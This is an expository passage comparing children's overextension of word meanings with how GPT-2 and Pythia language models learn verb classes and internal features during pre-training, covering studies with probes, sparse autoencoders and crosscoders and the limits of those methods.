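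The children were less likely to use a word too broadly if they learned it later. They overextended 45% of their first 25 words, 35% of the next 25 and 20% of the last 25. Part of this decline may be due to the study's design, because the diaries ended soon after the children learned the last words, which left them little time to overextend those words.

### Whether the meaning itself is too broad

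A child who calls a strawberry "apple" may not distinguish the two fruits clearly, may lack the word "strawberry" and choose the nearest one available, or may know the word but fail to retrieve it in time. Ferreira Pinto and Xu (2020), in *A computational theory of child overextension*, review evidence for all three explanations. Only the first would mean that the child's concept is too broad, so researchers test whether children make the same mistakes when they hear the words.

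Children who use a word too broadly when speaking often don't understand it that broadly. Some children in Rescorla's study pointed to a strawberry when asked for one, then called it "apple" minutes later. One child responded correctly to the names of at least five vehicles but called them all "car". Some children also misunderstood words this way, such as one who chose a toy train when asked for a car.

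Naigles and Gelman (1995), in *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, tested 99 children with average ages of 21 and 27 months. The children heard "dog", "cat" or "cow" and saw puppets, one of which sometimes matched the word. They looked longer at the matching puppet when there was one, and children who overextended words in speech did no worse than the others. Naigles and Gelman conclude that these errors in speech are a poor guide to what a child takes a word to mean.

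This kind of test can miss a meaning that is too broad, though, because a child who thinks "dog" also covers cats may still look at the dog as the better example. *Why is a pomegranate an apple?* (1998) reports a test in which 49 children could indicate which things were *not* apples or dogs. Children made errors in comprehension too, although those aged about two and two and a half made more when speaking. Overextension therefore occurs in comprehension as well as in speech, but Bergelson and Aslin (2017) describe the evidence for it in comprehension as far more limited.

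Ferreira Pinto and Xu show how the same knowledge can produce more errors in speaking than in listening. In their model, the probability of choosing a word for an object depends on how similar the object is to the word's usual referent and on how frequent the word is, $F$. When the child hears a word and has to choose an object, only similarity matters:

$$p(\text{word} \mid \text{object}) \propto \text{sim}(\text{object}, \text{word}) \times F(\text{word})$$

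$$p(\text{object} \mid \text{word}) \propto \text{sim}(\text{object}, \text{word})$$

Suppose "apple" is ten times as common as "strawberry", and the similarity between the two fruits is 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical. For a child looking at a strawberry, "apple" gets a weight of $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ and "strawberry" a weight of 1, so the child says "apple" 75% of the time. When the same child is asked to pick the strawberry from the two fruits, the strawberry gets a weight of 1 and the apple 0.3, so the child chooses correctly 77% of the time.

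Ferreira Pinto and Xu tested the model on 236 overextended nouns from earlier studies. In 55% of cases, the word the child had used was among the model's five most probable words, compared with 12% for guesses based on frequency alone. They then simulated an earlier experiment with children. The model correctly named 68% of objects whose names children usually learn early and 30% of those whose names they learn late. When tested on comprehension, it chose the right picture 92% of the time for both groups of words, even when the alternatives included a similar object. The children showed the same pattern but made more errors.

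These results don't prove that children choose words this way, and the similarities came partly from adults' word associations. But the results show that a learner can have the right concept and still say the wrong word.

### Colour and number words

Children say colour words well before the age at which they use them as adults do, which recent studies put at around three or four. Many psychologists have blamed the delay on children struggling to realise that these words refer to colour at all. *The Enigma of Number* likens sighted children's early use of colour words to that of blind children. At this stage, sighted children can say "yellow banana", but they can't pick out an unfamiliar object by its colour. Colours and numbers are both hard to isolate, because a child never sees red or three apart from objects, and most scenes contain several colours and several groups of things.

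Wagner, Dobkins and Barner (2012), in *Color word learning is a gradual inductive process*, argue that children understand much earlier that colour words refer to colour but apply each word to too wide a range of colours. They asked children to name the colours of 11 cardboard fish and then of 11 squares in a book, and analysed the answers of 98 children aged 22 months to five years. A child who called orange things "red" usually called red things "red" too. In 76% of cases where a child used a colour word wrongly at least once, the child also used it correctly both times for the colour it names, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

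Neighbouring colours accounted for 52% of the errors, against 27% expected by chance. Even among eight children who used no colour word exactly as adults do, 72% of the misused words were also used for the right colour. Wagner and colleagues conclude from the errors in a second experiment, which tested comprehension, that the categories really were too broad. The children's errors with "red" therefore differ from that of a child who calls a strawberry "apple" but can pick out a strawberry on request.

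Wagner and colleagues' results are good evidence that children can know part of a colour word's meaning before they know all of it. The evidence for gradual narrowing is weaker, because it comes from comparing more and less advanced children rather than following the same children over time. The analysis also left out six children who used only one colour word and who may not yet have understood that the words were about colour.

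Children can recite number words in order before they know exactly how many each word stands for. They usually learn the exact meaning of "one" first, then "two", then "three". Psychologists call a child who knows "one" and "two" but not "three" a two-knower. *Introducing Mr. Three* describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which two-knowers learned to identify a set of "three dogs". They could then identify other sets of three dogs, but did not extend "three" to other kinds of things. The meaning they had learned was too narrow, so refining a meaning can also involve broadening it.

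### Boundaries that keep moving

Some boundaries take much longer to settle. *Let's Talk About Emotions* cites studies of words for containers, colours and actions in which children took many years to use a whole set of related words as adults do. It takes so long because a child can't settle what "bottle" covers, for example, without also learning which things people call "jar", and each new word may take over objects that the child used to call something else. In one of the studies, Chinese children of preschool and primary school age used fewer verbs than adults for carrying and holding things, and they used those verbs for different actions than adults did.

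A learner can also appear to have learned a word's meaning before it has. *Logical word learning* describes a computer model that learns family words from examples. After five examples of "uncle", the model applied the word to everyone in the parents' generation. After 14, it applied the word only to the men, and by about 33 its use looked much like an adult's. But the model still had several possible definitions, which gave the same results for this family but could give different results for another. It needed about 45 examples to reach a definition that worked for families in general. A test that used only the familiar family would have counted the concept as learned too early, and a test of "harm" that used only familiar cases could do the same.

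Gupta, Patil and Baths (2021), in *Towards Using Diachronic Distributed Word Representations as Models of Lexical Development*, tried to measure how quickly children's word meanings settle. They took transcripts of 188 children between 18 months and three years old and trained a simple network on one month of speech at a time. Each word had a list of numbers based on the words around it, and the change from one month to the next was one minus the cosine similarity between the two lists:

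$$\Delta w_t = 1 - \cos(w_t, w_{t+1})$$

Common words changed less from month to month. This could mean that children settle on their meanings sooner, but the network also has fewer examples of rare words, so its estimates for them may vary more by chance. The relationship also held when Gupta and colleagues used word frequencies from adults' speech to the children. This only partly addresses the concern about chance, because words that parents use often are likely to be common in children's speech as well.

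### Verb classes in GPT-2

Researchers can check whether a language model learns what a group of words has in common before it learns how they differ. Psychologists disagree about which comes first in children. On the abstraction-first account, children learn general patterns early and use them to learn individual words. Children sometimes say things like "you can't happy me", which suggests that they have learned a pattern and applied it to a word that doesn't fit.

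On the exemplar-first account, children start by storing examples of what they hear, and general patterns emerge as the examples accumulate. Studies in which children first learned patterns tied to particular verbs, such as "kick", support this view. *Using Verb Extension to Gauge Children's Verb Meaning Construals* (Ma, Golinkoff and colleagues, 2021) also notes that young English-speaking children extend verbs cautiously to new actions.

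Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested which account better describes GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers. They used about 450 checkpoints from 400,000 steps of pre-training and found the same behaviour in three runs with different random starts. They took sentences from Wikipedia containing verbs from four classes and cut each one off just before a noun:

| Class | Verbs | Example | Sentences |
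|---|---|---|---|
| Giving | 35, such as "give" and "sell" | "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the" | 1,841 |
| Motion | 36, such as "go" and "walk" | "Toby accordingly goes to the" | 1,942 |
| Reciprocal | 16, such as "speak" and "meet" | "Cherry recalled Orr had refused to speak with the" | 465 |
| Spraying and loading | 16, such as "spray" and "smear" | "Ray and Devon then sprayed the table with the" | 404 |

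The next noun is usually a recipient after a giving verb and a place after a motion verb. Jian and Manning compared giving verbs only with motion verbs because both take "to", and reciprocal verbs only with spraying verbs because both take "with". The preposition therefore couldn't explain a difference in the model's predictions.

For each verb, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities over all the sentences with that verb. They then compared every two verbs using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is built from the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ that Chang and Bergen used:

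$$D_{JS}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. Suppose a model can predict only "public" or "airport", and assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20% after "give", 70% and 30% after "sell", and 20% and 80% after "go". The divergence is about 0.01 between "give" and "sell" and 0.28 between "give" and "go".

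Jian and Manning looked for learning about individual verbs by checking whether the average divergence between verbs of the same class had started to rise. They looked for learning about classes by calculating the share of verbs that passed a statistical test for being further from the other class than from their own.

The model's predictions never differed between verbs of the same class before they differed between classes. For giving and motion verbs, the difference between classes appeared about 50 training steps before differences within either class. For reciprocal and spraying verbs, both appeared at the same time. The difference between classes peaked at about step 3,000 for giving and motion verbs and step 1,000 for reciprocal and spraying verbs. Verbs of the same class kept diverging until training ended, so the model went on adjusting its predictions for individual verbs long after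 it had learned the classes.

They also followed four nouns through training: "public" and "family", which fit giving verbs, and "airport" and "scene", which fit motion verbs. The probability of "airport", for example, rose and fell in much the same way after different motion verbs until fairly late in training, but began to vary between giving verbs earlier. If the model had started with separate patterns for each verb and only later combined them, the rises and falls in each noun's probability after different verbs should have become more alike during training, but they hardly did.

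The 50-step lead is small and may amount to only one or two checkpoints. The two measures may also differ in sensitivity. The test for classes ranks the divergences, so it can detect a small but consistent difference before the average divergence within a class visibly rises. The finding that verb-by-verb differences never came first is stronger.

The later divergence within classes is also hard to interpret, because each verb appeared in different sentences, and some had very few (four for "play" and five for "refund"). As a model learns to use more context, its average predictions for two verbs can diverge because their sentences are about different things. Putting every verb of a class into the same sentences would show how much of the divergence comes from the verbs themselves.

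### From verb classes to sentence structure

Jian and Manning ran similar tests on sentence structure. One test compared verbs that need an object, as in "The truck hadn't astounded", with verbs that don't, as in "The truck hadn't fallen". Another test used relative clauses. In "The person that they sold the land to", the recipient has already appeared, so no noun should follow "to". In "The person thinks that they sold the land to", the sentence still needs a noun after "to".

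In all these tests, the model began to behave correctly for a whole class of verbs as soon as it showed any change for individual examples. But it learned relative clauses at different times for different classes, typically starting at step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for giving verbs. The model therefore learned something more general than a list of examples but less general than a rule of English grammar.

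The relative-clause test also gave a false early sign of learning. The model's predictions for the two kinds of sentence differed near the start of training, apparently before it could have learned the structure. Only one kind contained "thinks", and the early difference shrank when Jian and Manning varied that verb. A single word that differs between the test sentences can therefore make a model appear to learn a structure earlier than it does.

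Jian and Manning's model learned which verbs need an object within the first 100 steps, the verb classes after step 100, and relative clauses after about step 1,000. The measure for each skill stayed close to zero until the model began to learn it. Evanson and colleagues found a similar order, but their models improved on several skills in parallel. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Evanson and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement. Jian and Manning acknowledge that the order might reflect how common each structure is.

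### A learner that only counts

Perhaps the text alone would lead any learner to separate the classes first. To test this, Jian and Manning built a baseline that only counted which words appeared in the ten tokens after each verb in GPT-2's training text, leaving out words such as "the". They gave it more and more text, as a stand-in for training steps, and compared the verbs with the same divergence.

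The counts behaved differently from GPT-2. With little text, the giving verbs became less similar to one another because each had its own small set of examples. With more text, the sets overlapped more and the verbs became more similar. The giving verbs began to differ more from the motion verbs than from each other only at this stage. So learners given the same text don't necessarily find the classes first.

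Unlike the counter, GPT-2 uses the same weights for all its words, so a training example with "sell" can also change its predictions after "give". The classes are also regularities shared by many verbs, and according to the singular-value account, a network should learn such regularities early.

However, the baseline is a weak version of the exemplar-first account. Psychologists who favour that account usually assume that children draw analogies between stored examples, whereas the baseline keeps a separate count for every verb. A learner that stored examples but used similar verbs to fill gaps might separate the classes much earlier. Jian and Manning's results count against simple memorisation in one type of model, trained on English and tested mostly on verbs, but they don't show which account is right for children.

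### Whether the model is overextending

Early in training, GPT-2 makes nearly the same predictions after "give" as after "sell". This slightly resembles overextension, as when a child calls several animals "dog", but overextension requires a mistake, and similar predictions aren't necessarily wrong. The word "public", for example, can follow both verbs. Divergence measures how different two sets of predictions are, not whether either is correct. To show overextension, researchers would have to find the model giving too much probability to a word where it doesn't belong.

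Researchers could collect sentences in which the next word should be "squirrel" and measure the probability of "dog" at every checkpoint. If the model overextends "dog", its probability should rise above its final level and then fall as "squirrel" becomes more probable. Because models favor common words early in training, the test would also need a word that is as common as "dog" but doesn't name an animal. If that word's probability rose and fell in the same way, the cause would be frequency. Jones and McClelland's tiny transformer produced a similar rise and fall when it temporarily predicted that pines have leaves, so the pattern is possible in a network that predicts words.

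A probe could then serve as a comprehension test. If the activations already distinguished squirrels from dogs while the model still predicted "dog", the model would resemble the child who can find the strawberry but calls it "apple". If no probe could separate them, the model would be more like a child whose "red" includes orange. The test would need the usual comparison with an untrained network, as well as sentences in which no other word revealed the animal.

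The timing may also differ. Many of the early words that children overextended in Rescorla's study were first used normally for a month or more, whereas GPT-2 started with no measurable differences between verbs and distinguished them later. The studies also measured different things. Rescorla recorded which objects children named with a word, while Jian and Manning measured which nouns the model predicted after a verb.

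Children also have reasons for stretching a word that a model in pre-training lacks. A child who wants the squirrel but doesn't know its name can say "dog" and point. GPT-2 has every token in its vocabulary from the start and isn't trying to get anything. A rare word can still have too low a probability to be chosen over a common one, as "strawberry" does in Ferreira Pinto and Xu's model, so children and language models may be most alike in their preference for familiar words.

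When a child calls a squirrel a "dog", a parent can say "no, that's a squirrel" and point out its tail. Pre-training only moves the model towards the word the writer used. If the text has "squirrel", training lowers the probability of "animal" as well as "dog", even though "animal" would also have been correct. Post-training is more like a parent's correction, because people or other models judge answers the model has produced.

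## How features form and change direction inside a model

Jian and Manning found that GPT-2's predictions separate classes of verbs within a few hundred training steps, but predictions don't show how the model encodes those classes. The direction that encodes a concept at one checkpoint may be useless for finding it at the next. To follow a concept through training, researchers need a way to recognise it across checkpoints, even if each one encodes it differently.

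### Why separate dictionaries don't match

A probe can find only a concept that researchers have labelled in advance. Dictionary learning needs no labels. It looks for a set of directions, the dictionary, that can rebuild a model's activations from only a few directions at a time. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns an activation $a$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, then turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{a}$:

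$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training favours a close approximation and penalises active features, so only a small share of features is active on any token. Researchers usually name a feature after reading the passages where it is most active.

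A dictionary can hold far more features than an activation has numbers. Pythia-160M, a small open model, has 768 numbers per activation, and researchers have fitted a dictionary of 98,304 features to it. This is possible because the features' directions can overlap a little as long as few features are active at once, an arrangement called superposition.

Training one dictionary per checkpoint and looking for new features is an unreliable way to follow learning, because dictionaries differ even when the model doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. A feature's absence from the next checkpoint's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lost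 it.

The mismatch is less serious for the features that matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features which reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The others often come from a small group of dimensions that each dictionary divides up differently. But even with a perfect dictionary, researchers can't match features by direction if the directions change. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) builds a continual series of autoencoders across checkpoints to keep the dictionaries comparable. More often, researchers use a single dictionary for all the checkpoints.

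### One dictionary for all checkpoints

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes in several sets of activations at once. They used it to compare layers, and to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to checkpoints. If $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation at token $x$ in checkpoint $\theta$, then

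$$f(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{a}^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^\theta_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. All the checkpoints together produce one list of feature strengths, and each checkpoint has its own $W^\theta_{\text{dec}}$ for turning that list back into its own activation. So a crosscoder identifies a feature by the tokens on which it is active, and its direction can differ from one checkpoint to the next. Training minimises

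$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_\theta \left\lVert a^\theta(x) - \hat{a}^\theta(x) \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\theta \sum_i \Omega\left( f_i(x) \left\lVert W^\theta_{\text{dec},i} \right\rVert \right)$$

The squared term is the approximation error. The other term penalizes each active feature according to the size of its contribution, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The length of a feature's direction, its decoder norm $\lVert W^\theta_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$, shows how strongly checkpoint $\theta$ encodes the feature. Suppose a single feature accounts for a component of length $s in the activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length $c$. With the simplest penalty, $\Omega(c) = c$, the loss $(s-c)^2 + \lambda c$ is lowest at $c = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. If $\lambda = 1$, components of length 3, 0.6 and 0.4 at three checkpoints have reconstructed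 lengths of 2.5, 0.1 and 0. Each reconstructed length is the feature's strength $f$ times the decoder norm, and $f$ is the same at all three checkpoints. If $f$ is 2, the norms are 1.25, 0.05 and 0.

A larger norm therefore means a stronger encoding, but a weakly encoded feature can get a norm of zero. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large contributions, which distorts strong features less. They also checked the norms using probes that predicted from one checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The correlation between a feature's norm and its probe's error averaged −0.867, so features with larger norms tended to be easier to read from the activations. Because the labels came from the crosscoder, this result supports using the norm to measure readability but doesn't show that the features are real concepts.

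### Features that form around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, 20 of them from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps.

Some features were present before training began. A network with random weights still gives every token its own list of numbers, so a feature that is active on one particular token can exist at step 0. Most features in the two lowest layers of Pythia-160M were of this kind. In the middle layers, the norms of these features dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly declined. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Some rose abruptly and others gradually, and they peaked at very different times. Pythia's public checkpoints jump from step 512 to 1,000 to 2,000, so nobody can use them to determine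 much more precisely when these features began to form.

Features tended to stay once they formed. Most had a norm above 0.3 in over 60% of the checkpoints. That is a high share because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so even a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never faded would be present in only 66%.

Before step 1,000, the models mostly learned how often single words and word pairs occur. Their predictions quickly came to match these frequencies, as Chang and Bergen had found, and the training error approached the lowest value possible from these frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues conclude that pre-training has a statistical phase, then a feature-learning phase.

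They also estimated how much of the activation space the features fill. A feature at right angles to all the others counts as one dimension, and two features with identical directions count as half a dimension each. In Pythia-160M, the total fell at first, then rose after the turning point to about 70% of the 768 dimensions. This suggests the features present from the start moved closer together to make room for new ones.

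The pattern held in two more Pythia-160M models with different random starts. It also held when Ge and colleagues trained the crosscoder on different text, and when they used only 16 checkpoints. A GPT-2 model from Stanford also had features rising around step 1,000. The team couldn't test OLMo or BLOOM, two other open model families, because the earliest public checkpoints for those models come too late in training.

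### A change of direction

The features' directions also turned by nearly a right angle, on average, around step 1,000. They kept turning after that, but slowly enough that their final directions still resembled those just after step 1,000. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, so a clear resemblance is unlikely to be due to chance.

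A probe trained at one checkpoint can't detect a concept at a later checkpoint if the concept's direction has rotated by 90 degrees. For example, if a concept lies along $(1, 0)$ at step 512 and along $(0, 1)$ at step 2,000, a probe with weights $w = (1, 0)$ gives it a score of 0 at step 2,000, however strongly the model encodes it.

I would be careful about calling this a rotation, though, 

because most of these features barely existed before step 1,000. A decoder vector with almost no length still has a direction, but that direction may be little more than noise. Much of the apparent turn could then be features acquiring a direction for the first time. Repeating the comparison with only those features that had a substantial norm on both sides of step 1,000 would show how far established concepts really move.

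Other measurements point to a reorganisation at about this time. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, a measure of the weights and a measure of the training updates to them both peak at step 1,000. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes an early phase in Pythia and OLMo 2 when activations collapse onto a few dominant directions. This phase coincides with the warm-up, when developers gradually raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

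### The output layer

The output layer, which turns the final activation into a prediction, changes in the same period. It holds a list of weights $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the token's score is $h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the final activation. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted a crosscoder to these weights at 32 checkpoints. In all three Pythia models they studied, the weights changed most between steps 512 and 1,600.

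Word categories became readable from the weights at about the same time. The researchers trained probes for 35 broad categories from the word database WordNet, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the typical probe's accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were readable by step 1,000. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou, 2025) found a similarly early organisation by meaning and grammar in Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. Common words and function words such as "the" reached their final representations first, which fits the strong effect of frequency on the order in which models learn words.

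Pythia's warm-up ends at step 1,430, making it an obvious possible cause of the change in the larger Pythia models. To test this, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million weights. Halving the warm-up did not change when the output layer's features typically peaked. Making the output layer learn four times as fast moved the peak from step 64 to step 32, and making it learn four times as slowly moved it to step 128, with little effect on the final error. The experiment shows that the timing depends on training settings, but it doesn't explain the change in the larger models because these peaks come well before step 1,000. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, although it was not clearly distinguishable from chance. The timing measured in Pythia can't be assumed to hold for other models.

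### From word endings to plural nouns

Simpler features tend to peak earlier, but the tendency is weak. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1, for a single word or token, to 5, for a theme that connects varied contexts. The correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.31.

Some well-understood types of features form in a clearer order. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a sequence it has already seen, and features tied to a particular kind of context, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The mechanism for continuing repeated sequences depends on information about preceding tokens, which may explain why preceding-token features appeared before the features that continue sequences.

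A decoder norm shows that a feature is present, and a model may hardly use it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured how much each feature contributes to a task. They studied Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each, and tested whether the models made verbs agree with their subjects. For a sentence opening $x$ such as "The octopi", they compared the probabilities of the wrong verb, "has", and the correct one, "have":

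$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

A feature's indirect effect is the rise in $m$ when the researchers set the feature to zero. If "have" has a probability of 6% and "has" 2%, $m$ is −1.10. If removing a feature makes both 4%, $m$ becomes 0 and the indirect effect is 1.10. To save computation, Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total, which they call the relative indirect effect, or RelIE:

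$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0 at three checkpoints has RelIE values of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. Because RelIE uses absolute values, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks equally important at both.

RelIE was usually better than the decoder norm at showing at which checkpoint a feature mattered. In one comparison of Pythia checkpoints, at 128 million and 1 billion training tokens, Bayazit and colleagues removed important features one at a time and measured the damage at each checkpoint. The relative damage at the two checkpoints had a correlation of 0.93 with RelIE and 0.32 with relative decoder norms. The gap was smaller in most other comparisons, and norms occasionally did better.

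Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. At roughly 2 million tokens per step, that is from about step 64 to step 2,000, so the rise spans the change of direction that Ge and colleagues found. Agreement with irregular plurals came by 1 billion tokens, before agreement across a distracting clause. The features that mattered changed as well:

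| What the feature responds to in Pythia-1B | RelIE at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

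Features for grammatical groups replaced features for particular words and word pieces. Accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but the replacement continued, so a model's behaviour can be steady while its features still change. OLMo changed similarly over a longer period. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, features often served one language early in training and several later. One feature responded to words for "boss" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. By the end of training, the features that mattered most for agreement overlapped more between languages, though less so for Hindi and Arabic.

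The researchers described the features by hand, and some early ones had no clear description. Ge and colleagues' results offer some independent support. In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features marking the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Removing a few dozen features disrupted subject-verb agreement.

### School subjects across time, layers and scale

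In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) studied a broader range of concepts than agreement. They used about 26,000 exam questions to look for features related to nine subjects, from physics to history. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the finished Pythia-12B and applied it to 25 checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of the subject features were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share then rose unevenly. It fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps, and ended above 99%.

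An autoencoder trained on the finished model can find a concept in an earlier checkpoint only if that checkpoint already encodes the concept in roughly its final direction. If directions change as much as Ge and colleagues report, the autoencoder could miss a concept that is present at step 500. These figures are therefore better evidence of when features settle into their final directions than of when they first appear.

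Sawmya and colleagues also distinguish early subjects (physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy) from late ones (history, biology, chemistry and business). But each early subject had at least 12 features and each late one had no more than 7, so the early subjects had more chances for one to fire. History's three features had general labels such as "Social Dynamics and Influence", and all three also counted towards philosophy. The split may reflect the labels more than what the model learned first.

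Many subject features were active in the first few layers, nearly inactive in the middle layers and active again in the final layers. Autoencoders trained on middle layers mainly detected features near their own layer, so whether a concept seems present can depend on which layer researchers choose.

The share of active features jumped from under 5% in the model with 160 million weights to about 95% in the one with 410 million. To compare the models, the researchers rotated each smaller model's activations to match those of the 12-billion-weight model. One measure of how well the activations matched also rose sharply at 410 million weights, which could account for part of the jump.

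### Whether specific or general comes first

Bayazit and colleagues found that features for particular words appeared earlier in training than features for classes. Jian and Manning found that GPT-2 never distinguished individual verbs before it distinguished classes of verbs. The two studies used different measurements, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. The evidence that models learn classes first is also weaker than it first appeared.

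Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, applied Jian and Manning's tests to simulated learners that could only memorise. Each learner kept a separate estimate for each of 71 verbs, so nothing it learned about "give" could affect "sell". In one version, the estimate for verb $v$ moved smoothly from a uniform guess $U$ to the verb's true distribution $P_v$ as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1:

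$$\hat{P}_v = (1 - \alpha)\, U + \alpha P_v$$

Class differences still appeared first in 85% of 5,400 runs, which supports the suspicion that the two tests differ in sensitivity. Early on, the divergences already rank correctly, but they are too small for the average within a class to exceed the 0.01 threshold in the test for individual verbs.

Another memorising learner counted words and added a constant $k$ to every count. With a vocabulary of 1,000 and 20 words observed after a verb, a word seen once gets a probability of $(1+k)/(20+1000k)$. This is about 100 times the probability of an unseen word if $k$ is 0.01, but only 1.1 times if $k$ is 10. When $k$ was low, each example changed the learner's probabilities a lot and it learned differences between individual verbs before verb classes; a high $k$ reversed the order. Jian and Manning's own counting baseline used a single value, 0.5,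 so its contrast with GPT-2 doesn't show that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction. The simulations don't show that GPT-2 memorises either, because GPT-2 uses the same weights for every verb.

The studies also looked at different parts of the model at different times. Jian and Manning measured final predictions, which already separated verb classes by step 300. In a GPT-2 model from the same Stanford series, Ge and colleagues found that most middle-layer features began to form only around step 1,000. The early differences between verb classes may therefore come from coarse word statistics. Bayazit and colleagues studied the middle layer, and their clearest examples start at 1 billion tokens, or about step 500.

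Features for specific words can also produce general behaviour. If separate features for "vans", "elitists" and "men" all raise the probability of "are", the model will treat these plurals alike without having a feature for plurals. Crosscoders may favour word-specific features because information about individual tokens exists from step 0, and because a feature for a broad distinction is active on many tokens and so incurs a larger penalty when active features are penalised.

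Probes don't have that bias, and they found general information early. By training step 512, a probe used by He and colleagues could classify the subject as singular or plural from Pythia-6.9B's final activations with almost perfect accuracy, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. The probe was tested on nouns it had not been trained on. This is a little like Jean Berko's 1958 experiment, in which children who had never heard the word "wug" gave its plural as "wugs", although here the nouns were new only to the probe.

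Information about a whole class therefore seems to be available about as early as the word-specific features. On this reading, later training changes which features the model relies on. Measuring class information and word-specific features in the same layer of the same model, at closely spaced early checkpoints, would test this. Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that the two can always be separated, because a network may store information about a word and about its class in the same weights.

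### What crosscoders miss or merge

A crosscoder leaves out part of what a model encodes, and it can leave out more of a finished model than of an early one. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia-1B's activations with the crosscoder's approximations, the prediction error rose by 0.03 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 after 4 billion and 0.54 after 286 billion. The crosscoder may therefore miss concepts that form late.

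It can also make a concept seem to form later than it did. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model, Gemma 2 2B, with its post-trained version. A crosscoder with the simple penalty found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only after post-training, but most of them were detectable in the base model too. Some were so weak in the base model that the penalty removed them there, like the component of length 0.4 in the example above. For others, the crosscoder had represented the same information in the base model with a different combination of features. Keeping only the strongest features, without penalising their size, largely solved both problems.

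The opposite error is to split one concept into several. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long repeated passages, each during a different part of training. At nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000, only one of them was active, and larger dictionaries split the concept into more features. Counting each feature as a separate concept would imply that the model twice lost one concept and gained another.

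The choice of checkpoints can affect how many features appear to decay. In He and colleagues' study of Pythia-1B's output layer, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, but that share fell to 0.02% when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256. Decoder norms can also mislead. *fmxcoders* reports that in crosscoders trained across layers, the norms spread evenly although only one or two layers determined when a typical feature was active. If the same happens across checkpoints, which nobody has shown, a feature could seem to exist before it does. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features found in only one of the models compared are often hard to interpret because they tend to be active on many unrelated things.

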